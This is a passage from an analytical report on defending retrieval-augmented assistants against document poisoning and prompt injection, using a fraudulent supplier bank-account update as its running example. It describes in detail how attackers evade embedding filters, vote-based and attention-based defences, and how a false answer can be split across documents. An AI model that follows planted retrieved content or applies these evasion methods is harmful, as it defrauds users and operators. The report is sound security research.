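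These figures come from easy conditions for the attack. The knowledge bases held at most 127 clean passages for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA, so few passages competed for the top five places, and the answering models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each result comes from a single run. A later test in the same paper, with the same answering model, retriever and number of passages, gave 71% on Natural Questions, compared with 88% in the main test. That gap is wider than the 5 to 9 points by which ToxicRAG beat its closest rival there. Lu and colleagues tested no defences and did not measure how easily a filter could spot the documents, so the claim that they pass for ordinary text is based only on how they read.

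The most useful test would compare fraudulent updates with genuine ones. Neither attack study did this, and Kumar and Sahaym list it among the omissions from their own filter tests. For the payment assistant, a filter seems unlikely to separate the two, because both notices name the supplier, say that the old account is closed and give a new number. Only the account number makes one of them fraudulent, and both numbers are new to the filter.

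### One changed number

An insider may only need to edit one figure in an existing document, which leaves its style, length, author and subject unchanged.

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) measured how little such an edit moves an embedding, using the kind of tax and benefits text that government assistants draw on. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Over 174 pairs of passages that differed in one number, the average similarity was 0.9989 with one common encoder and 0.9979 with another. On 100 pairs from real US Internal Revenue Service publications, it averaged 0.9996 and never fell below 0.9974. The size of the change in the number made almost no difference. Raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the similarity at 0.9998, and changes of under 1% moved the embedding as much on average as changes of over 100%. None of the 174 edits would have crossed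 a detection threshold of 0.05.

Patil also offers a proof that this must happen. If an embedding is the average of one vector per token (a word or part of a word), then changing t tokens out of n can move the average by at most t/n times the largest change in any single vector. The proof assumes that the unchanged tokens' vectors stay the same, but in modern encoders each token's vector depends on the tokens around it. The proof therefore does not strictly apply to modern encoders, and the measurements are better evidence.

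Only filters that rely on embeddings miss the edit; anyone who compares the old and new text will find the changed number at once. Comparing them doesn't show which number is right, so Patil proposes a registry of claims. RAGShield uses text patterns to extract each figure and what it refers to, such as the standard deduction for a single filer, in dollars. It then looks up what other sources give for the same item and flags a figure that contradicts them. A separate calendar check flags changes made outside the season when the government normally announces new rates.

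In the main test, RAGShield caught all 430 altered figures, while a baseline using only embeddings missed 82%. But the test was made easier because the registry always held a correct value to compare with. Patil built it from the same IRS passages and altered only figures that appeared in at least two of them. Only 86 of the 199 distinct items appeared in two or more passages. The share could be even lower in a company's files, where a supplier's account number may appear only on one contract.

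The false-positive test was also very easy. RAGShield raised no false alarms on 100 clean passages, but these were general encyclopaedia passages with no government figures for it to check. A harder test would use the first document to announce a genuine new rate, which contradicts every older source just as a forgery does. The calendar is meant to help in this case, and it gave the right answer in eight test cases, but it can't help with changes that follow no published schedule, such as a supplier changing banks.

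When the attacker knew how RAGShield worked, overall detection across seven evasion strategies fell to 69%. Every successful evasion relied on the extraction step failing to recognise the figure. Corrupting the registry also reduced detection, to 83% with up to a third of its sources poisoned and 46% with all of them poisoned.

That last result shows that a registry compiled from the knowledge base is not outside evidence, because it includes any changes an insider has made there. If the insider can edit both the contract page and the old email, the two will agree on the false account number. An operator can get past the detection bound only if the registry has different editors from the knowledge base, as a supplier master file kept by the purchasing department might. Signing documents does not help against this attacker, who can sign the altered version with a valid key.

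### Ordinary documents that act together

A filter that judges documents one at a time can also miss a group of documents that each look unremarkable. Pathak and Sharma studied this with an ingestion check for hubs, which are documents that the retriever would return for unusually many questions. The operator keeps a list of sample questions, called sentinels, and rejects any document that too many of them would retrieve. An attacker who targets a single question does not need a hub, because several documents that match that question and few others will pass the check and can fill the retrieved set.

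The test used a knowledge base of 100,000 documents and retrieved ten passages per question. Ten planted documents written in ordinary prose passed the check and filled all ten places. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then repeated the planted claim on 88% of the targeted questions. The claim was a meaningless code, which made successes easy to count but does not represent a plausible falsehood well.

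Checking uploads in batches helps up to a point. A test for batches of near-identical documents caught the simplest form of the attack every time. When the attacker spread the documents further apart, a combination of tests still reduced the attacker's share to about 4.5 of the ten places. Tightening the thresholds did not reduce it further at any false-positive rate up to 10%. These later experiments mostly placed points directly in the embedding space, without writing matching documents.

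Pathak and Sharma then state the detection bound for this setting. Let A be the distribution of attack batches with a given spread and B the distribution of legitimate batches on a single topic. For every defence in a defined class and every spread, the share of attack batches flagged minus the share of legitimate batches flagged is at most TV(A, B), and the attacker may choose the spread that makes this distance smallest. The proposition makes three assumptions:

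- The defence decides only from the embeddings of the documents in the batch and from the sentinels.
- Attack batches and legitimate batches contain the same number of documents.
- The decision is a measurable function of those inputs, possibly with some randomness. (Measurability is a technical condition that any practical program meets.)

A rule for single documents fits this scheme if one flagged document counts as flagging the whole batch.

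The first assumption excludes any defence that analyses the documents' wording, checks who wrote them, compares them with the existing knowledge base, or monitors users' queries. The paper's abstract claims that the attack defeats every ingestion-time filter, which goes well beyond the proposition. For example, RAGShield's registry check can run at ingestion, but it is excluded because it analyses the text and consults other sources.

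The proposition also does not show that the distance is small. As evidence that it is, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of batches, using every feature they could compute from the permitted inputs. It separated attacks perfectly from batches of real documents from the existing collections, with an AUROC of 1.00. The researchers also built a second kind of legitimate batch by moving the embeddings of real documents to the thinly covered regions where attacks occur. Against these, the classifier's AUROC was 0.46, about the same as guessing, and it flagged 4.2% of the attacks and 3.8% of the legitimate batches. They argue that this is the fair comparison because a legitimate upload on an obscure subject would land in the same regions. That is reasonable, but they did not measure how often real uploads look like this. If they rarely do, a filter could block such batches while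 rejecting few legitimate uploads. The classifier's failure is also only indirect evidence that the distance is small, since a better classifier might succeed.

The proposition does not cover evidence from users' questions, which proved effective in detecting attacks. A legitimate new batch of documents on a topic soon matches many different questions, whereas an attack batch matches only one. In a test with 300 targets, a detector that looked for recently added groups of documents matching so few questions caught all of the attacks, at a 1% false-positive rate. Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that the signal weakens when the targeted question is popular or the planted documents are no longer new, and that attackers can submit questions of their own. With the payment assistant, a genuine set of papers from one small supplier may also match only one question, namely which account to pay.

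### What a good disguise costs the attacker

The bound severely limits detection only when the distance is close to zero, so how much it matters in practice depends on how close attackers can get and whether their documents still reach the model. The evidence suggests that attackers can manage this much more easily by starting from a genuine text than by disguising an artificial one.

In medical tests by Kumar and Sahaym, the retriever returned few of the template-written texts once the giveaways were removed. When they instead edited real medical passages to change only the key fact, the retriever returned 96% of them, and the trained filter missed every one. On Natural Questions, passages edited this way reduced the filter's AUROC to 0.518. Legal contracts were harder to imitate. The retriever returned 76% of the edited passages and the filter missed half of those, so about 38% got through.

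Writing poisoned documents in natural prose also makes them somewhat less likely to be retrieved. On MS MARCO, the planted documents reached the top five for 88% of questions with PoisonedRAG's method, limited to one document per question, and for 66% with ToxicRAG's. ToxicRAG still succeeded more often overall because its documents were more persuasive once retrieved. In Pathak and Sharma's tests, the attacker gained nothing by optimising text word by word to match a question. A perplexity filter flagged all of that text and none of the plain prose that served the same purpose.

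Even if one filter has an AUROC near 0.5, others may still detect the poisoned text. An edited copy of a genuine passage closely resembles the original, so if both are in the knowledge base, comparing near-duplicates could reveal that they disagree on one fact. An operator would then have to decide which is the forgery and which is the honest revision. If an insider overwrites the original, there is no pair to compare unless the system keeps old versions.

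The false fact can sometimes expose the poisoning too. A careful clerk would find a bank account in a country where the supplier has no business odd, and a filter could look for the same mismatch. To avoid this, the attacker has to get an account in a plausible place. The poisoned notice then differs from the real one only in its account number, which has to be checked against a source the attacker does not control.

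We don't know how often real poison meets this standard. Researchers wrote all of the poison in these experiments, and they generally knew the target question and could place a document where the system would index it. Many real attackers will be less careful, and filters will catch some of their documents. But the attackers who would gain the most from a single payment have the most reason to copy a genuine notice, and a fraudster who has corresponded with the company may already have one.

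## Marking retrieved text as data

Boundary marking assumes that some poisoned documents will get past the filters, and it removes nothing from the retrieved set. Delimiters, labels or encodings show the model which part of its input is retrieved data, and the operator instructs the model not to obey anything in that part. If this works, the payment assistant can read a ticket that contains a hidden command and use the ticket's information about the supplier without obeying the command.

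### Why models need the marks

A RAG system joins the operator's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved passages into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Most systems label each part with a role, such as "system", "user" or "tool". But these labels are also tokens in the same sequence, and the model follows them only to the extent that it was trained to.

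David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the typed text separate from the command so that the database never executes that text. Language models have no equivalent, because they process instructions and data in the same way.

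In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) made a similar comparison with early telephone networks, which carried control tones and voices on the same line. Callers who could reproduce the tones made free calls until the networks moved the control signals to a separate channel. The researchers wanted a separate channel for language models too, but saw no straightforward way to build one with the architectures of the time, so they proposed marking the data instead.

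### Delimiters, marked words and encoded passages

Spotlighting, as they named it, comes in three forms. In each, the operator's instructions explain the mark to the model.

- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the retrieved text.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that "invoices are due monthly" becomes "invoices^are^due^monthly".
- Encoding rewrites the whole passage in a scheme such as base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. The model has to decode it.

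Hines and colleagues tested these on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a command to reply with only a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. A plain warning not to take instructions from the document hardly helped, while delimiters cut the rate by about half and datamarking cut it to 3.1%. In question answering, which is closer to RAG, datamarking gave rates of 8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1% for GPT-4 and 0% for the older text-davinci-003. Encoding did best, with 0% on summaries and 1.8% on questions.

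Those encoding results came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which became much worse at ordinary language tasks when its input was encoded. Some of the apparent protection may therefore have come from the model's difficulty reading the documents. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models and observed occasional decoding mistakes. For the payment assistant, decoding one digit of an account number incorrectly would be a serious mistake even without an attacker.

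These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2023 or earlier, the command was crude, and an attack counted as successful only if it completely took over the reply. Hines and colleagues also advised against using delimiters, since an attacker who learns the symbols can copy them. They proposed generating a new random marker for each request. If the marker has k characters drawn from a set of N, a single guess is right with probability 1/Nᵏ, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. This makes the marker hard to forge, but the model may still obey a command inside correctly marked text.

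It is also unclear why marking works. Hines and colleagues suspected that it makes the source of the text more obvious to the model, but said they lacked a clear understanding. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that inserting markers every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of emails worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack phrases. The Gemini researchers expected this method to work poorly against attacks in some languages. If they are right, marking works more by disrupting particular phrases than by showing the model where text came from, so a good result against one attack is weak evidence that marking will stop another.

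### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers also train models to rank their sources of instructions in what is known as an instruction hierarchy. Usually the operator comes first, then the user, then retrieved text and other tool outputs. During training, the model is given conflicts between these levels and rewarded for following the higher one. Two research defences, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, apply a similar idea with two levels. They divide the input into instructions and data, and train the model on examples in which the data contains commands the model should ignore.

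Both did well on fixed sets of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested them and ten other defences against adaptive attackers. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated methods that repeatedly revise an attack based on the target's responses, and also ran a public competition with over 500 participants.

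Much of the testing used AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools such as email and calendars. Its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The results were the same for prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive attack. StruQ, tested on a simpler task, failed in every case. Human participants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

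The version of spotlighting that Nasr and colleagues describe uses delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had advised against, so we cannot infer from the result how well datamarking or encoding with random markers would work. The attackers also had plenty of computing power and could see how the target responded. An employee who can question the assistant all day gets the same kind of feedback, but a stranger who files one support ticket and never sees the answer does not. Nasr and colleagues defend these generous assumptions by arguing that a defence should be judged against the strongest attacker. The 95% figure is probably too high for a casual fraudster, but 1% is too low for anyone more determined.

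They also suggest why the training failed. In image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks gave little lasting protection, but generating new attacks throughout training gave some, at least against attacks of the same kind. Developers of large models have since moved towards this second approach.

### Developers' figures

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to mislead its browser agent. The attacker tries a command in a simulator, then revises it based on the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that work and repeats the cycle.

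OpenAI's later tests show a large improvement. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the operator, and on 3.77% of indirect ones, in which the command arrives through a tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, a failure rate of 0.21%. OpenAI used the same family of automated attackers, GPT-Red, to train and test Astra, so the result may overstate the model's resistance.

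Outside attackers provide a harder test. The security company Gray Swan has built a benchmark from attacks submitted to public competitions. The attacks are meant to make an agent steal data, destroy it or move money. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a competition of this kind, which involved several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. Anthropic and OpenAI publish results from Gray Swan's tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan test.

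| Model | Source | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier test) | The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Schneier on Security | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Schneier on Security | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schneier on Security | not given | 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | not given | 27.0% within 15 |
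| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | OpenAI | not given | 8.5% within 15 |

Anthropic's card lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0%, while OpenAI's lists it at 27.0%. The two companies evidently ran slightly different tests, so the 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra are not strictly comparable.

An attacker's chance of success rises sharply with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Opus 4.5, with p at 4.7%, that gives 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates were 34% and 63%, which suggests that some scenarios resisted nearly every attempt while others failed within a few. An attacker who can file tickets freely can look for the weak scenarios, so the operator would do better to plan around the success rate for many attempts than the rate for one.

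Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. Success rates can also depend on the attacker. On a selection of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found that human participants collectively succeeded on all of them and an automated search on 69%. OpenAI found the reverse with the automated attacker GPT-Red, which succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

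None of these figures comes from an assistant that answers questions from a company's documents. The benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent takes a harmful action, and changing one line of an answer may be easier or harder for an attacker than causing such an action. The downward trend is encouraging, but an operator would have to measure the rate for its own assistant.

### A false account number is data

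Suppose two planted tickets reach the payment assistant. One hides a command to give the attacker's account number to anyone who asks about the supplier. The other says that the supplier has changed banks and lists the attacker's account number. Marking the tickets as data gives the model a reason to ignore the command, because a ticket has no authority to direct the assistant. The second ticket contains no command. The model correctly treats its text as data and still reports the attacker's account number, because it appears to answer the question.

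This would still happen if marking worked perfectly and the model never followed an instruction in a retrieved passage. The clerk asks which account to pay, and the operator has told the model to answer from the retrieved passages. Both instructions are legitimate, and following them means reporting the number in the ticket. The mark also doesn't help the model choose between genuine and fraudulent notices, because the software marks both the same way. Detection depends on the statistical distance between the two, and an identical mark does not increase it.

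In the GPT-5.2 tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, plain false statements succeeded on roughly half of the questions, which gives a rough idea of the risk that remains after marking. If marking had blocked every injected instruction but had no effect on false statements, an adaptive attacker could have switched to false statements and still succeeded on about half of the questions. Marking would have been worth having, but the remaining risk would have been large, and better marking could not have reduced it.

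*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey by Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), attributes data poisoning partly to the model's excessive trust in its context and classifies injected commands as a separate, indirect attack. A vendor's low prompt-injection rate is therefore not evidence that its product resists false facts.

Many company documents consist of instructions to people, which blurs the line between facts and commands. A finance manual, for example, may require a second signature on large payments. The assistant has to tell the clerk about that rule without treating it as an order to itself, and Hines and colleagues warn that models sometimes accidentally follow instructions meant for human readers. Even a model that makes this distinction perfectly will still relay a forged rule as accurately as a real one.

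Labels could also identify each passage's source. The software could mark one passage as from the supplier master file and another as from an unverified ticket, and the operator could instruct the model to prefer the first. This might well help with the false account number, but it relies on an accurate record of each passage's origin and a model that applies the preference every time. It also fails if an insider has changed the master file.

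### Whether prompt injection can be prevented

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that an attacker may always be able to trick them into misusing privileges they hold for someone else. He accepts that marking data makes attacks harder, but warns against products that claim to stop them. He advises security teams to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, and says a system that cannot tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model.

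OpenAI reached a similar view two weeks later in its article on Atlas, comparing prompt injection to scams and social engineering and writing that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI sells Atlas, so this admission presumably goes against its commercial interest.

Both statements are from December 2025, and results have improved since. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser test scenarios. This is the best evidence against the pessimists. But if the scenarios were a random sample, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence, and real attackers don't choose scenarios at random. On Gray Swan's broader test, attacks on the same model succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. Marking and training have made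 injection much rarer on the strongest models, but testing can't rule out a successful attack.

A guarantee is possible if it concerns the software around the model. David C recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model, and points to designs by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. He also quotes a simple rule that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a more elaborate Microsoft system that uses information-flow control. Ordinary software labels each piece of data by how far the operator trusts it, passes the label on to anything derived from that data, and blocks actions that the label does not permit. Microsoft, which also uses spotlighting, says FIDES prevents indirect injection deterministically.

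This is consistent with OpenAI's remark that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees challenging. Nobody can yet guarantee how a model will respond to every possible ticket, but a program can guarantee that no ticket will trigger a payment, provided that the labels are right and every payment goes through the program. Limits on tools and actions rest on the same principle.

The same labels can protect against a false fact if the operator writes a rule for it. For example, the software might refuse to enter an account number into a payment form when the number came from a ticket. This would block a supplier's genuine new number as well as the attacker's, because the rule checks where a number came from, not whether it is correct. The protection is also lost if the assistant only displays the number and the clerk types it into the bank's website, because the label isn't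 copied with it.

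## Comparing and voting across retrieved passages

When a false account number gets past the filters, the system can still compare it with the other passages retrieved for the same question. A planted ticket may contradict a contract, an email and several invoices. Defences that use this disagreement are designed to keep poisoned passages from determining the answer, even when some remain in the retrieved set. They work only if enough of the other passages are unpoisoned and contain the right answer.

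### Answering from one passage at a time

An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the passages together, so one persuasive passage can change how the model treats the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence called RobustRAG that keeps the passages apart:

1. The system divides the k retrieved passages into groups, by default with one passage in each.
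2. The model answers the question from each group alone, or says that it doesn't know.
3. Software combines the answers in a way that limits how much any one of them can count.

For multiple-choice questions, the last step is a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to count because two answers can agree without using the same words. Xiang and colleagues offer two methods for free text.

Keyword aggregation extracts the important words and phrases from each answer and counts each of them once per answer, so a poisoned passage gains nothing by repeating itself. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold:

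μ = min(α × n, β)

Here n is the number of passages that produced an answer, and the operator sets α and β. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords alone.

Decoding aggregation combines the answers while the model is writing. For each new token, the model calculates every candidate's probability separately for each passage, and the system adds up each candidate's probabilities across passages. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one poisoned passage can add at most 1 to a candidate's total. If the leading candidate is not far enough ahead of the next, the system uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages.

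### How many poisoned passages flip a vote

Suppose the payment assistant retrieves ten passages and takes a simple vote. Six of them (ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8) give the supplier's current account. The passage ranked 4 is an old invoice with an account the supplier has since closed. The other three don't answer the question, so they don't count, and the current account wins 6–1.

The system still retrieves only ten passages after an attack, so k′ planted passages push out the k′ lowest-ranked legitimate ones. Xiang and colleagues count the votes of the remaining legitimate passages. If the winner leads the runner-up by more than k′ votes, the attacker cannot change the result, because each planted passage adds at most one vote to a rival.

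| Planted passages | Votes left for current and closed accounts | Lead | Result guaranteed? | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 1 | 5 | Yes | Current account wins 6–2 |
| 2 | 6 and 1 | 5 | Yes | Current account wins 6–3 |
| 3 | 5 and 1 | 4 | Yes | Current account wins 5–4 |
| 4 | 5 and 1 | 4 | No | Closed account ties 5–5 |
| 5 | 4 and 1 | 3 | No | Closed account wins 6–4, or the attacker's wins 5–4 |

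The guarantee ends at four planted passages, but an attacker who wants the money needs five because their account starts with no votes. An insider who edits existing passages needs fewer, because each edit removes a true vote and adds a false one. Editing three of the six correct passages produces a 3–3 tie, and editing four gives the attacker's account a 4–2 win.

### What the certificate promises

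This kind of certificate guarantees a minimum quality for the answer to one question. The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows the model, the defence and the question. It is much stronger than a low attack success rate, which a better attack can raise.

The guarantee applies only if at most k′ of the retrieved passages are poisoned, and the certificate does not measure how likely that is. Calculating the certificate also requires the legitimate passages and the correct answer. Researchers have both for a benchmark, but an operator cannot check whether a live answer is certified. For short free-text answers, Xiang and colleagues count a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, so a certified response could also contain a false answer.

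The RobustRAG evaluation used 100 questions per question-answering dataset, with ten passages from Google Search, one of them poisoned. With the small models Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, RobustRAG certified 69% to 71% of multiple-choice news questions, 31% to 38% of open-ended news questions and 26% to 36% of Natural Questions. With five poisoned passages in ten, the certified share fell to zero. Two real attacks did less damage than the certificates allow for. With a single poisoned passage, they succeeded at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG, compared with 37% to 100% against the undefended system.

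The keyword method has a weakness that matters for private facts. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. Even when all ten passages yield an answer, the threshold is only 2, so two matching false answers always get their keyword into the final prompt. When five or fewer passages yield an answer, one false answer is enough. The certification procedure, as printed, includes only keywords from legitimate answers, so it does not seem to cover this case. The case may have been rare with web results, but a company's files will often contain only one or two passages with a given account number.

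### Finding the passage that dominates the answer

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, keep the passages together and look for signs that one is dominating the answer. They reason that a few poisoned passages can override the rest only if the model relies on them unusually heavily. Their Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter) estimates this reliance from attention weights, numbers inside the model that show how strongly each word of the answer draws on each word of the input. Choudhary and colleagues treat these weights as a rough indicator of influence, not proof.

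The filter adds up the attention each passage receives and converts the totals to percentages. Some versions count only the 5 or 10 tokens in each passage that receive the most attention. If the variance of the percentages is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the highest percentage and recalculates. It stops when the variance falls below the threshold, or when it has removed as many passages as the operator assumes an attacker could plant.

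Choudhary and colleagues set the variance threshold at 26.2, using clean news questions. If one of ten passages receives 30% of the attention and the others share the rest equally, the variance is about 44, so the filter removes that passage. But if six poisoned passages receive 13% each and four unpoisoned ones receive 5.5% each, the variance is only 13.5, so the filter keeps all six poisoned passages.

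The paper states four assumptions:

- Fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned.
- The legitimate passages agree on the correct answer, and at least two of them support it.
- The defender can read attention weights, either from the answering model or from an open model used as a stand-in.
- The attack tries to make the model give a particular answer, using passages that state or strongly imply it.

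Choudhary and colleagues say that corrupting a majority of the retrieved passages defeats every aggregation defence, including RobustRAG, unless the defence has an external source of truth. Suppose six passages give one account and four give another. The six could be honest and the four poisoned, or the reverse, with identical texts in both cases. A rule that uses only those texts must choose the same account in both cases, so it will be wrong in one.

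With one poisoned passage in ten, the filter reduced attack success to an average of about 5% to 7% on each of three datasets. With a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, however, injected instructions still succeeded on 19% to 29% of Natural Questions targets, compared with 33% with no defence. Attacks designed to spread attention more evenly reached a 35% success rate, although Choudhary and colleagues tried them on only 20 questions per dataset. Each question took up to 10,000 seconds of computing, which they consider impractical at scale, but three hours of computing would be little obstacle to an attacker seeking one large payment. Attackers must also know the model's internals and the exact legitimate passages, which is a better protection, at least against outsiders.

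*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for contradictions instead. The model answers from each passage separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for conflict. The system then finds the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. This tie-break could settle a disagreement between one contract and one ticket. Favouring rank makes sense for web search, where rank partly reflects a site's reputation. But a company's retriever usually ranks passages by similarity to the question, and an attacker can increase that similarity by rewriting the ticket.

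### Retrieving more passages

Retrieving more passages should dilute the poisoned ones, but PoisonedRAG still had a 41% success rate with 50 passages. However, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that attacks weaken sharply when the knowledge base contains more correct information. Their benchmark, RSB, covers 13 attacks and 7 defences. It uses five standard question sets and two expanded versions of each, which add texts that give the correct answers.

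These are attack success rates on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini answering from five passages:

| Attack | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, template version | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 88% | 50% | 20% |

The two findings are consistent if we count only the passages that state the correct answer, instead of all the passages. In the original Natural Questions collection, most searches returned only one correct text. Retrieving more passages mainly added irrelevant ones, which don't contradict the poison. If five of 50 passages give the false answer, one gives the correct answer and the other 44 give no answer, the false answer still leads 5–1. The expanded collections supplied more correct answers, and many of these outranked the poison and kept it out of the top five.

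That second effect may explain an apparent conflict with *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, where adding correct knowledge did much less to stop CorruptRAG than PoisonedRAG. In the RSB tests, the retriever rarely returned the template texts once there were many correct ones, so their persuasiveness no longer mattered. When CorruptRAG texts do reach the model, they can outweigh several correct passages. Zhang and colleagues found that retrieving more passages made CorruptRAG more effective on the medium expansion.

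An operator could add more correct documents about each supplier, but would first have to establish which account number is correct. It would then be simpler to store that number in a protected register and have the assistant look it up there.

### When honest passages are outnumbered

The assumption of an honest majority is reasonable for a web search on a popular subject, where an attacker would have to get several sites into the top ten. It is much weaker for a knowledge base that the attacker can write to. Voting counts passages regardless of who wrote them, and someone who can file one ticket can probably file five. In the tests by Pathak and Sharma, ten planted documents took all ten places.

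The RSB tests on Natural Questions went beyond RobustRAG's guarantee, because poisoned passages filled most of the five retrieved places. RobustRAG still cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 31%, and that of CorruptRAG's template version from 89% to 25%. However, it answered only 43% of the targeted questions correctly under either attack. This protection is useful, but it was measured against known attacks and is not certified.

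Private facts make the attacker's job easier. If the supplier's account number appears only in the contract, two planted tickets win the vote. The AV Filter may also remove the contract, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge, because the only document that answers the question may attract most of the attention.

Voting can also give the wrong answer when nobody is attacking. When a supplier changes banks, the first notice of the new account is outnumbered by invoices that list the old one. A majority vote will keep giving the clerk the old account until enough new documents arrive or someone removes the outdated ones. The operator could tell the system to prefer the newest passage, but that would help an attacker who puts the latest date on a false notice. Xiang and colleagues exclude timestamps as evidence because attackers can manipulate them. They take the same view of search rank, although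 ReliabilityRAG uses it.

### A false answer split between two documents

An attacker can sometimes succeed without controlling a majority of the retrieved passages. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a false answer between two documents. Neither document states the false answer, but a model that reads both can infer it. Defences that look for one dominant passage or a direct contradiction therefore have less to detect.

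The paper's headline success rate of over 80% comes from tests without a defence. The table shows the success rate against each defence, with two malicious documents among ten retrieved passages and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the answering model. The figures in brackets are for PoisonedRAG, also limited to two documents.

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% (32%) | 90% (76%) | 83% (51%) |
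| AV Filter | 72% (17%) | 75% (49%) | 60% (37%) |
| ReliabilityRAG | 57% (20%) | 79% (65%) | 76% (50%) |
| RAGForensics, in which a language model inspects each passage | 48% (9%) | 51% (13%) | 54% (8%) |
| FilterRAG | 41% (3%) | 15% (12%) | 57% (37%) |
| RAGDefender | 29% (1%) | 24% (13%) | 42% (7%) |

The AV Filter and ReliabilityRAG did worse than RAGDefender, a clustering filter, on all three datasets. ReliabilityRAG generates an answer from each passage separately, but only to decide which passages to keep. It then gives the model the surviving passages together, which puts the two halves of the false answer in the same prompt. Its poor results therefore do not show that isolating passages is ineffective.

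The paper also reports "bypass rates", the share of otherwise successful attacks that still succeed with a defence switched on. These do not match the success rates in the table. A 90% bypass rate for the AV Filter on Natural Questions would mean that attacks succeed on about 80% of all questions, but the table gives 72%, so the success rates are safer to use.

The attack reached these rates only after Zhang and colleagues added tuned phrases that present the planted text as authoritative or tell the model how to reason from it. Finding the phrases took 4,000 calls to the target system, and the attacker could then make up to 25 more calls per question. Without the phrases, success on Gemini fell to between 40% and 66%. A model trained to ignore instructions in retrieved text might resist some of these phrases, but the paper doesn't test this. The published examples begin with the user's question,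 so a simple text comparison might catch them.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model. On Natural Questions, the attack was less effective against the much smaller Llama-2-7B, at 46%, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that better reasoning makes a model more vulnerable. Newer models may connect the two documents even more readily, or may be better at detecting that the connection is suspicious.

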